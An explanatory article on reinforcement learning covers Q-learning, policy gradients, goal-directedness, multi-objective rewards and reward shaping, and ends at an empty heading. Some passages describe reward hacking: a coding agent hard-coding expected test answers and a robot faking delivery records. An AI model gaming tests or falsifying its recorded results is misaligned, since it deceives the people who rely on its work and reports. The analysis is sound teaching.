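# Reinforcement learning agents as goal-directed systems: learning by trial and error, using sub-goals, adapting to change, and what this means for prediction and control

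## How trial and error produces goal-directed behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Nobody tells the system which action was right, whereas in supervised learning a person supplies examples with the correct answers. In unsupervised learning, an algorithm searches for structure in data without being given any answers. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play chess and Go above human level, robots that handle objects, and language models that work through mathematical problems.

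Reinforcement learning agents often look purposeful. They fetch things that become useful only later and accept small losses for larger gains, although no programmer specified those steps. People who build these agents or predict their behaviour need to know where this apparent purpose comes from and how far to trust it.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers call the learner an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The surroundings return a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. This loop is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rule that determines the reward. "Markov" means the present state contains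 everything that matters for what comes next.

Real agents often don't have such a complete view. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of a maze where an agent that sees a door could be in many different places, each of which may require a different action. The agent has to work out where it probably is from what it has observed so far.

The agent's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

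$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy, and an action has a value in the same sense:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

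Reward is immediate, while the value of a state is a forecast of the rewards to come. A state that gives no reward itself can therefore have a high value because it leads to later rewards.

### A robot, a key and a locked door

Suppose a robot has to reach a room. It gets a reward of 1 when it arrives, which ends the run, and no reward for anything else. The short route takes 7 steps, 3 to reach a key and 4 more through a locked door to the room. A detour that avoids the door takes 12 steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

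The payment on the seventh step has waited through six steps of delay, so the short route is worth $0.9^6 = 0.53$ at the start. The detour is worth $0.9^{11} = 0.31$. An agent that picks the higher value goes for the key, although the key itself pays nothing. (Some authors count every step in the exponent, as Murphy does in his own example. That would give 0.48 and 0.28, with the same ratio between the routes.)

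The moment after the robot picks up the key, four steps remain and the state is worth $0.9^3 = 0.73$. This value makes getting the key work like a goal, although it is only a means to the reward. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, note that practitioners often treat states with high reward as end goals and states with high value as sub-goals. Nobody has to program "get the key" into the robot, but the state description has to include whether the robot is holding the key. If it records only the robot's position, the square in front of the door is the same state with or without the key, and no single value can be right for both cases.

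The choice also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. At 0.99 the two routes are worth 0.94 and 0.90, close enough for a slightly wrong estimate to reverse their order. At 1 both are worth 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer the shorter one. At 0 both are worth nothing from the start, because only the next reward counts. Murphy interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At 0.9, the robot therefore behaves as if a run would last about ten steps, which is shorter than the detour.

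### Learning the route

So far the values have come from someone who can see the whole map. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience. One-step Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, and after each move it corrects one entry:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\right]$$

The error, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $S'$, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the error to correct.

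Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, every entry in the table starts at zero, and the robot finds the 7-step route by chance. The first six moves earn no reward and lead to states whose entries are all zero, so their own entries stay at zero. The seventh move earns a reward of 1, and its entry becomes $0 + 0.5(1 - 0) = 0.5$. On the second success, the sixth move leads to a state with an entry of 0.5, so its own entry becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, and the seventh rises to 0.75. Each further success makes the entry for one earlier move positive, until the positive entries reach back to the start.

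| Successes so far | Move 1 | Move 3 (takes the key) | Move 5 | Move 6 | Move 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.149 | 0.626 | 0.844 | 0.992 |
| In the long run | 0.531 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The entry for the first move doesn't change until the seventh success, and even then it is only 0.004, less than a hundredth of the correct value. On the detour, the first move's entry wouldn't change until the twelfth success. Deciding which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a late result is called temporal credit assignment. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes it as the biggest problem a reinforcement-learning agent faces.

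One remedy is to wait until the end of the run and correct the estimated value of every move towards the return that followed it. The first move's estimate would then rise to $0.5 \times 0.53 = 0.27$ after a single success. When outcomes depend partly on chance, however, the return from one run is a noisy estimate of the average, and methods that look a moderate number of steps ahead often do better than those that use a single step or the whole run. Another remedy is to let the agent choose among options, which are courses of action that last several steps, so that a long task requires fewer decisions.

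The agent can't learn this way until it has first succeeded. If four moves are open at each step and only one exact sequence of seven works, random choice finds it on average once in $4^7 = 16{,}384$ attempts. An agent that finds the detour first and then always takes the action with the highest entry may never discover that the key route is better. So the agent has to keep trying actions that look worse, which lowers its reward in the short run. The simplest scheme picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time, say one move in ten, and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry.

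Exploration also affects what the agent learns. In a well-known teaching problem, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the edge gives −100. When one move in ten is random, Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off during training. With the same grid and rewards, a related method called Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge, because it updates each value estimate using the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. If the share of random moves gradually falls to zero, both methods learn the path along the edge.

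### Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning estimates values and reads the policy off them. Policy-gradient methods skip that detour and change the policy's own parameters $\theta$ in whatever direction raises the expected return $J$. In the simplest form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t|S_t)\right]$$

In words: run the policy, and make each action that it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed.

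In the two-route example, the choice of route can be treated as a single action, with one parameter setting the probability of the key route, which starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one run through the door raises that probability to 0.57. One run by the detour lowers it to 0.46, because the detour also earns a reward and the update makes it more likely too. The key route comes to dominate only because its updates are larger on average. Practitioners therefore usually subtract a baseline from each return, such as the average return of 0.42. A detour run then counts as worse than average, so runs by either route make the key route more likely.

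Language models learn in much the same way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The network already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is the form a policy needs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that policy gradients suit language models partly because these methods work directly on policies that choose at random according to probabilities, which is how language models usually generate text.

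The reward often comes from a second network, called a reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this model scores the finished response and how the training algorithm uses the scores to estimate values and improve the policy. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, a program can supply the score. Either way, the algorithm may have to assign credit to hundreds of tokens from a single score at the end, which is the robot's credit problem on a larger scale. A discount factor of 0.9 would be useless here because, at the first token of a 500-token response, it would multiply the final reward by $0.9^{499}$, which is effectively zero. Where a task has a known end, the designer can set the factor to 1, but then the return favours a short answer over a long one only if the reward does. The same holds for a language-model agent, which is a language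 model that acts through tools over many steps.

### Learning with and without a model of the world

Q-learning and basic policy-gradient methods are model-free, meaning the agent learns what to do without learning how its environment works. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which it uses to plan by predicting what its actions will lead to.

After one success, a model-based robot has seen all seven transitions and the final reward. Without moving, it can work backwards from the reward to calculate the value of each step (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, down to 0.53 at the start). The table needed seven successes before it held any value for the start. Many systems mix the two approaches. In Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991), an influential early design, the agent learns from each real step, uses the same step to update its model, and then practises on steps that the model generates. *Agentic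 Large Language Models* (2026) presents this line of work as the background to the world models that language-model agents now use.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that looking up a stored value is fast, while computing one from a model takes time and resources. But planning lets an agent adapt more easily to change. If a route closes, the agent can correct that part of its model and compute new values, whereas a model-free agent has to relearn its stored values through experience. An error in the model can also make the plan wrong, however carefully the agent computes it.

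### Three meanings of "goal"

In discussions of these agents, "goal" can mean the reward the designer wrote, a target the agent receives as input, or a purpose an observer infers from the agent's behaviour. Switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

Much of the field assumes that a designer can express any goal as a reward, a single number to add up and maximise. This is known as the reward hypothesis. Amir and colleagues cite recent theoretical work suggesting that some meaningful goals cannot be expressed this way. Even when a goal can be, designers can still choose the wrong reward. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common source of such errors: reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they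 want only as a means.

The key is a means of this kind. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by adding a bonus of 0.2 each time the robot picks up the key, and suppose the robot can drop it and pick it up again in two steps. Once the robot holds the key, going on to the room is worth 0.73, while dropping and retrieving the key forever is worth $0.9 \times 0.2/(1 - 0.81) = 0.95$. The best policy under this reward therefore never opens the door. With a bonus of 0.15 or less, the robot would still go on to the room, so the designer might not notice the flaw until somebody raised the bonus.

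A goal can also be an input. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a|s,g)$ takes the target $g$ alongside the state, so one network can pursue many goals, such as reaching a particular room or a charging station. In the simple version that Murphy describes, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. A graded version rewards similarity, for instance between a camera image and a sentence describing the desired scene. An engineer can identify the goal and change it, but this changes the behaviour only as far as training has taught the network to use $g$. If $g$ was "the far room" in every training run, the network could ignore it without losing any reward.

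An observer can see only what the agent does, not its reward code or input. The post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* takes up a proposal for this situation by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah: an agent is goal-directed if there is some goal such that one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. The circumstances must be new because different programs can behave identically in familiar ones. For example, a noughts and crosses program that searches ahead for the best move can play exactly the same games as one that reads its moves from a giant table. If the rules change slightly, the searching program adapts, while the table-based program keeps playing moves for the old game.

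The discussion beneath the post gives good reasons to doubt the idea it explores, that goal-directed simply means model-based. Systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, learned without a model and still seem to pursue victory. A program that solves simple mazes by following the right-hand wall has no model either, yet it reliably gets out. The commenter who raised the game-playing systems treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which seems the better view for prediction. It is most useful to know over what range of changes we can still predict a system's behaviour from its inferred goal.

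The goal a designer rewards, the goal named in the input and the goal a policy learns to pursue can differ in the same robot. Suppose the robot is rewarded for reaching a room named in its input, and in every training run the only route to that room is through a locked door. A policy that has learned to go through the locked door earns the same reward as one that has learned to go to the room, and nobody can tell the two apart until the room is somewhere else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent then competently pursues the wrong goal.

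### Habit and goal-directed action

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because pressing brings food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. The pressing looks the same in both cases, so the test is to make the food worthless to the rat and see whether its behaviour changes at once, before it has had a chance to learn from the new result.

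In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and afterwards injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three sessions, those rats no longer ate the pellets. When the researchers returned the lever, which no longer delivered food, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the first trials, although pressing had never made them sick. The usual interpretation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats combined their knowledge that pressing brings pellets with their knowledge that the pellets are now bad. In a follow-up, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Making the pellets worthless sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second, because long practice had turned pressing into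 a habit.

Kool and colleagues describe the standard link to reinforcement learning, in which model-free learning corresponds to habit and model-based learning to goal-directed control. To see why, suppose the robot has practised the key route until its stored values are accurate, while every other entry in the table is still zero. If the room then stops giving a reward, the first move still has its stored value of 0.53, so the robot sets off for the key as before. Each run moves the correction back by one move from the end, just as in the original learning, so the first move's value does not begin to fall until the seventh unrewarded trip. A planning robot whose reward model includes the change computes a value of zero for both routes and has no reason to fetch anything.

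People use both model-free and model-based learning. In a task that Kool and colleagues describe, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's planet the rest of the time, and the participant may find treasure on either planet. Suppose a ship lands on its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner picks the same ship again, because that choice led to reward. A model-based learner switches, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet. Participants' choices show a blend of the two patterns. When the experimenters gave them a second task that loaded their working memory, the model-based pattern almost disappeared. Children show almost no sign of it. Kool and colleagues propose that the brain weighs the extra reward from model-based planning against the effort it takes.

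The test can also be used on artificial agents because it requires no access to their internals. A pass shows only that the agent's behaviour responds to the value of this outcome after this kind of change. A large model-free network might also pass if its training was varied enough to have included similar changes.

### Why reward need not become the agent's goal

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward, and puts the claim in a testable form. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent can collect a lot of reward in training without having this preference.

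The reason is that the return appears in the policy-gradient formula only as a multiplier on the update. A positive return strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and the policy need not represent the reward at all. Suppose a switch one step from the robot's starting point registers a reward of 1 without a trip to the room. Pressing it has the higher value, 1 against 0.53. But if the robot never pressed the switch in training, no update favoured pressing it, so the trained policy has no particular tendency to do so. If the robot did press it while exploring, the updates will have strengthened pressing, and the trained robot will stand at the switch instead of going to the room.

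The disagreement is mostly about how widely this claim applies. Turner limits it to model-free policy-gradient training, the family that includes the algorithms REINFORCE and PPO. The question post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the opposing view of gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. For example, if a planner's world model predicts that the switch gives a reward of 1, the planner will head for the switch the first time it sees one, because its algorithm chooses the highest predicted reward. Capable agents may well combine learned habits with planning, so we cannot rely on Turner's argument for reassurance about all of them.

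Reports of reward hacking do not establish whether an agent pursues reward itself. A coding agent that satisfies a test in an unintended way, by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem, may be pursuing reward, or its training may have strengthened a bad way of passing tests. To tell which, researchers would have to offer the agent a choice between one action that passes the test and another that earns the reward.

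## Setting the reward when there are several objectives

So far the robot has had one thing to achieve, but most real tasks have several. The operator of a driverless taxi wants it to be safe, punctual and cheap to run, and these aims can conflict because driving faster saves time but adds risk. The learning methods described above need a single number after each step, so somebody has to decide how much delay is worth how much risk and build the answer into the reward.

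### Can one number express any goal?

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one number. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal.

The easiest case is a goal that consists of one exact way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward for this case by giving the agent +1 whenever it takes the action that the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise. This works, but it is little help to a designer, who would have to know the right action in every state beforehand. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

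A single reward number can fail when the goal is a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some such goals no suitable reward exists if the reward may depend only on the agent's latest experience. For example, suppose the robot passes through two corridors, keeping left or right in each, and the designer accepts any run in which it changes sides. Left-right and right-left must then both score higher than left-left and right-right. But each pair of runs contains one left and one right in each corridor, so the two pairs have the same total score, and the acceptable runs can't both score higher than the others. The designer can fix this by recording in the state which side the robot took first, just as the state had to record whether the robot was holding the key.

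Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the most complete answer. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two histories, even if only to call them equally good.
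- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a discount factor, which may vary with the step.

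The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The fifth is new and makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone.

The dispute is then whether real goals meet the conditions. Completeness is open to doubt because some people think values such as justice and mercy can't be measured on a common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a designer who writes down a reward gives up goals that can't be compared in this way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the choice of conditions as an open question and list other ways of writing goals, some of which can express more than an ordinary reward.

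Another, more practical dispute is whether a single number can represent several objectives. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that methods built for several objectives solve special cases. The reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) contests this. Skalse and Abate later proved a theorem that supports the reply on one point. A single reward defined on the same states and actions can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several scores only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximising the lowest score, giving one objective strict priority, and counting how many scores reach a threshold.

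### Three policies and two wards

Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to an east ward and a west ward. If it serves only the east ward, it makes 10 deliveries there in a shift and none in the west, a score of (10, 0). Serving only the west ward gives (0, 10). If it alternates, it loses time travelling between the wards and scores (4, 4).

A vector reward has one number for each objective. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. All three policies are on it, because switching from any of them to another makes one ward worse off. A policy scoring (3, 4) would not be on the front, because alternating dominates it.

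*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) favours vector rewards, which give each objective its own score, because they show trade-offs that a single number hides. But the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, only narrows the choice, and the agent can follow only one policy at a time. Scalarisation turns the scores into one number for the agent to maximise.

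The usual method is linear scalarisation, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weight $w$ on the east ward and $1-w$ on the west, the three policies score $10w$, $4$ and $10(1-w)$. At least one of the extremes scores 5 or more for any weight, so alternating never wins. A designer who wants both wards served could adjust the weights for months and see the robot switch from one ward to the other. Alternating loses because (4, 4) falls short of the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through (5, 5). If alternating scored (6, 6), any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

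### Balance in every run or on average

A utility function is a rule for rating a set of scores. Suppose the hospital cares about whichever ward does worse, so utility is the lower of the two scores. The designer still has to decide when to apply the rule, because the timing changes which policy is best. The table adds a fourth policy, in which the robot tosses a coin before each shift to choose the only ward it will serve.

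| Policy | Scores in one shift | Average scores | Utility of each shift, averaged | Utility of the average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East only | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| West only | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

If both wards need supplies every shift, alternating is best, with 4, and the coin toss is as bad as serving only one ward, because one ward gets nothing each shift. If the wards have storerooms and only the long-run average matters, the coin toss is best, with 5. "Treat the wards fairly" could mean either, so the designer has to specify whether the balance should hold in every shift or on average.

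Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give a realistic example of each. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average power use and average delay. A patient who goes through a treatment once cares about how that one treatment turns out.

The distinction also clears up part of the argument over single numbers. A single reward can express balance within each shift if the state includes the deliveries made so far. The robot receives a reward only when the shift ends, equal to the lower count. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover adding information to the state.

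Adding memory of the current shift doesn't help with balance on average. The expected reward of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected rewards, so the toss can never beat both. Yet in the last column of the table, a toss between east only and west only scores 5, while each alone scores 0. The hospital's preferences therefore break the independence condition, which implies that a toss between two equally good policies is no better than either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly notes that goals that limit a cost may require random behaviour, whereas a single reward always has a best policy without randomness.

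I don't think the hospital is irrational to want this. The hospital could also avoid the problem by treating a month of 30 shifts as one run. The robot could then serve each ward on alternate days and make 150 deliveries to each, compared with 120 if it alternated within every shift. A single reward could express that goal, but the state would have to include the month's counts and the horizon would be 30 times as long.

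Some problems require balance over several timescales at once. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, three workers share three daily tasks that involve toxic substances. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. On the most toxic task, rated 70, the best worker has a skill of 0.75 and receives about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily harm curve's midpoint of 25. After 30 days, though, the worker has received 525, which is above the monthly curve's midpoint of 400. Giving the task to one of the others for a day exposes that person to about 28 or 56, depending on the worker, and both doses are above the daily midpoint. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods apply utility on only one timescale, whereas a responsible employer would have to consider all of them.

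### How scalarisation methods compare

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), Shah and Jeewa (2025) measured how many good trade-offs different methods find. Their first test was Deep-Sea Treasure, in which a submarine searches for treasure. The more valuable treasures lie farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The version they used has ten policies on the Pareto front, and the ones between the extremes are hard for linear weights to reach, as (4, 4) was in the hospital example.

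Shah and Jeewa compared linear scalarisation with Chebyshev scalarisation, which aims to minimise the largest weighted shortfall of any score from its ideal value. In the hospital, the ideal would be (10, 10). Each extreme falls short by 10 on one ward, while alternating falls short by 6 on both, so with equal weights this method selects alternating. They trained both methods with 11 different weightings and repeated the experiment ten times. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated score vectors for each action instead of reducing them to one number.

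| Method | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Linear scalarisation found only the two extreme solutions out of ten, yet it reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, a common measure of the region that the solutions dominate. Anyone who compares methods on hypervolume alone could miss that the linear method found no compromise between the objectives.

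The second test, Four-Room, had three objectives and 64 weightings. Linear scalarisation did better than Chebyshev, finding 12 solutions against 9 according to Shah and Jeewa's table, although their text says 14 against 11. Either way, most of the 64 training runs added no new solutions. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states. The study covers only two small simulated worlds, so it doesn't establish which method is generally best. But it does show that a method that can represent a compromise in principle may still fail to learn it, and that trying more weightings is a poor way to find compromises.

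### Agents that need their scores after training

An agent that balances its scores within each run has to know what it has scored so far. The robot should go west if it has already made four deliveries to the east ward, and east if it has made four to the west. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that such an agent may therefore need its reward signal even after it has stopped learning, a consequence that earlier research had overlooked. An ordinary agent in an unchanging environment doesn't need it, because its fixed policy depends only on the state.

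Their argument is based on a worked example. The first step gives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability, and in the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. Utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that can see the first reward chooses the other one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. Without that information, it chooses wrongly half the time and ends those runs with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

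A model that predicts the reward could replace the missing signal, but in this example it learns to predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't show which reward the agent received. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe route that always gives a reward of (3, 3). An agent trained on true rewards but deployed with predicted ones still takes the risky route and averages 2. If the designer trains it on predicted rewards from the start, it can learn to take the safe route and score 3. The designer therefore needs to know before training which signals will be available afterwards.

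The hospital robot can easily meet this requirement because it can count its own deliveries. The requirement is harder to meet for robots whose reward in the laboratory comes from motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras that the customer won't have. A broken sensor could also change an agent's behaviour even if its policy stays the same. The requirement doesn't apply in some cases, for example when the environment involves no chance or when all the reward arrives at the end of the run.

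### Objectives that appear and disappear

The set of objectives can change during a run. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, built a system for this and tested it on a simulated robot that feeds cats. The cats wander around a 30-by-30 grid, and each disappears after a fixed number of steps. The system runs a separate copy of a policy for each cat, with the objective of getting that cat fed. At regular intervals the copies bid for control, and the highest bidder steers the robot until the next auction. The system adds a copy when a cat arrives and removes one when a cat leaves.

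Without a penalty for bidding, every policy would bid as high as it could, so Shabadi and Mallik subtract an amount proportional to the bid from the policy's reward. They penalize only the winner in one version and every bidder in the other. A policy's gain from winning is the difference between the reward it expects if it steers the robot and the reward it expects if another policy does. If two cats are sitting together, that difference is small, because a robot on its way to one cat is also on its way to the other.

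When every bidder pays and there are at least three policies, the policy with the most to gain usually wins. If the largest gain is $G_1$ and the second largest is $G_2$, its probability of winning in equilibrium is $1 - G_2/(2G_1)$. With gains of 10 and 8, the more urgent cat gets the robot 60% of the time.

In the cat test, the score was the number of cats fed minus the number that disappeared unfed, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. The auction scored 72.52 when every bidder paid and 49.44 when only the winner did. The best competing method, which also gives each objective its own policy but estimates urgency differently, scored −10.27. A single policy trained on the combined reward scored −51.59. The auction still worked well with up to 14 cats after training with at most 8. Its advantage was smaller on two Atari games. In Air-raid, it scored about 3,900 and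 a single policy scored 3,549, but the single policy's results varied so much between training runs that the gap is only weak evidence of an advantage.

The auction works with a changing list of objectives, but it doesn't resolve the hospital's question about balance, because the overall score is still a plain sum. Shabadi and Mallik also acknowledge that one urgent cat in a far corner can draw the robot away from a group of less urgent ones. All the objectives in their tests are of the same kind. Combining different kinds, such as feeding a cat and avoiding a collision, would require bids on a common scale, which brings back the problem of weights.

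### Bonuses for sub-goals

Designers also add rewards when there is only one objective, because an agent learns slowly from a single reward at the end. This is known as reward shaping, and a typical example is a bonus for reaching a sub-goal, such as picking up the key. (The next section deals with how agents find sub-goals for themselves.)

The previous section showed that a bonus of 0.2 makes the robot drop the key and pick it up again forever. To find where this starts, call the bonus $b$. The loop takes two steps and pays on the second, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth

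$$0.9b + 0.9^3b + 0.9^5b + \dots = \frac{0.9b}{1-0.81} = \frac{0.9b}{0.19}$$

Going on to the room is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The loop is worth more once $b$ exceeds about 0.154.

That limit also depends on the distance to the room and the discount factor. If the room were 20 steps from the key instead of 4, going on to it would be worth less, and the limit would fall to about 0.029. A bonus that works in a small test building could therefore cause looping in a larger one. With the original distance and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be about 0.02, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to future bonuses.

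Abel and Ho illustrate the same problem with a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself each day she improves on the day before. If there is no penalty for getting slower, she earns the most reward by improving, slipping back and improving again. The remedy is to make the penalty for slipping back equal to the reward for improving.

Potential-based shaping does this exactly. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

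$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 1 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, and is always 0 at the end of the run. Picking up the key then adds 0.9 to the reward, and dropping it subtracts 1. Each step the robot takes with the key subtracts 0.1.

Once the robot holds the key, a drop followed by a pick-up is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = -0.19$. Repeating this forever is worth $-0.19/0.19 = -1$. Going to the room is worth $0.729 - 1 = -0.271$. Without any bonus, repeating the cycle is worth 0 and going to the room is worth 0.729, so shaping lowers both values by 1 and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

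The same thing happens with any potential. Each state the robot passes through adds its discounted potential to the return when the robot arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, with a minus sign, and it doesn't depend on what the robot does. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that shaping rewards must have this form to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

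The robot still learns faster. In the table in the previous section, the value of picking up the key stayed at zero until the fifth success. With this shaping, it rises to 0.45 the first time the robot picks up the key. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, although a designer who knew those values would not need to train the robot. With that potential, every correct move would give a reward of exactly 0 and every mistake would give less, so each reward would show immediately whether the move was correct.

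The potential also has to be 0 when the run ends. If the robot still had a potential of 1 for holding the key when it entered the room, the door route's value at the start would rise by $0.9^7 = 0.48$ and the detour's would stay the same. The best route could then change.

Even with the right formula, training may not find the best policy. The formula also preserves any mistake in the original reward, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Results with shaping can vary widely. When Shabadi and Mallik gave the single-policy cat feeder a bonus based on the distance to the nearest cat, its average score rose from −51.59 to −14.15, but the standard deviation across the ten training runs was 41.88. A bonus based on the cats' expiry times raised the average only to −47.62.

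### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward as the designer wrote it but defeats the purpose of that reward, as with the robot that keeps dropping its key. Further training tends to make the problem worse because the written reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

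Shabadi and Mallik's training experiments include a borderline case. When they removed the fee for bidding, each policy still earned reward only for its own cat, and a high bid carried no penalty. All the policies learned to overbid, and performance fell. This is milder than the key loop because the overbidding didn't produce a high overall score. But the cause is similar, in that the reward gave each policy an incentive to do something the designers didn't want. Charging a fee for bids fixed the problem, although when the fee was too high, the policies tended not to bid at all.

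Ghasemi and Crowley argue that combining many values into one number encourages agents to exploit the gap between that number and what people care about. They offer no measurements, but the hospital example shows how the choice of scalarisation can matter. Suppose the robot, while alternating between wards, finds a way to register 96 deliveries to the east ward that it never made. Its recorded score goes from (4, 4) to (100, 4). If the reward is the sum of the two scores, it rises from 8 to 104, so training would strongly favour the trick. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, it stays at 4 and the robot gains nothing, unless it can also fake deliveries to the west ward.

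## Dividing a long task into sub-goals

Well-designed bonuses can help a robot learn a seven-step route. But many tasks last hundreds or thousands of steps, and no designer can work out a bonus for every useful stage. Hierarchical reinforcement learning instead splits the decisions between levels. An upper level chooses what to achieve next, such as getting the key, and a lower level chooses the movements that achieve it.

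### Why long tasks are hard

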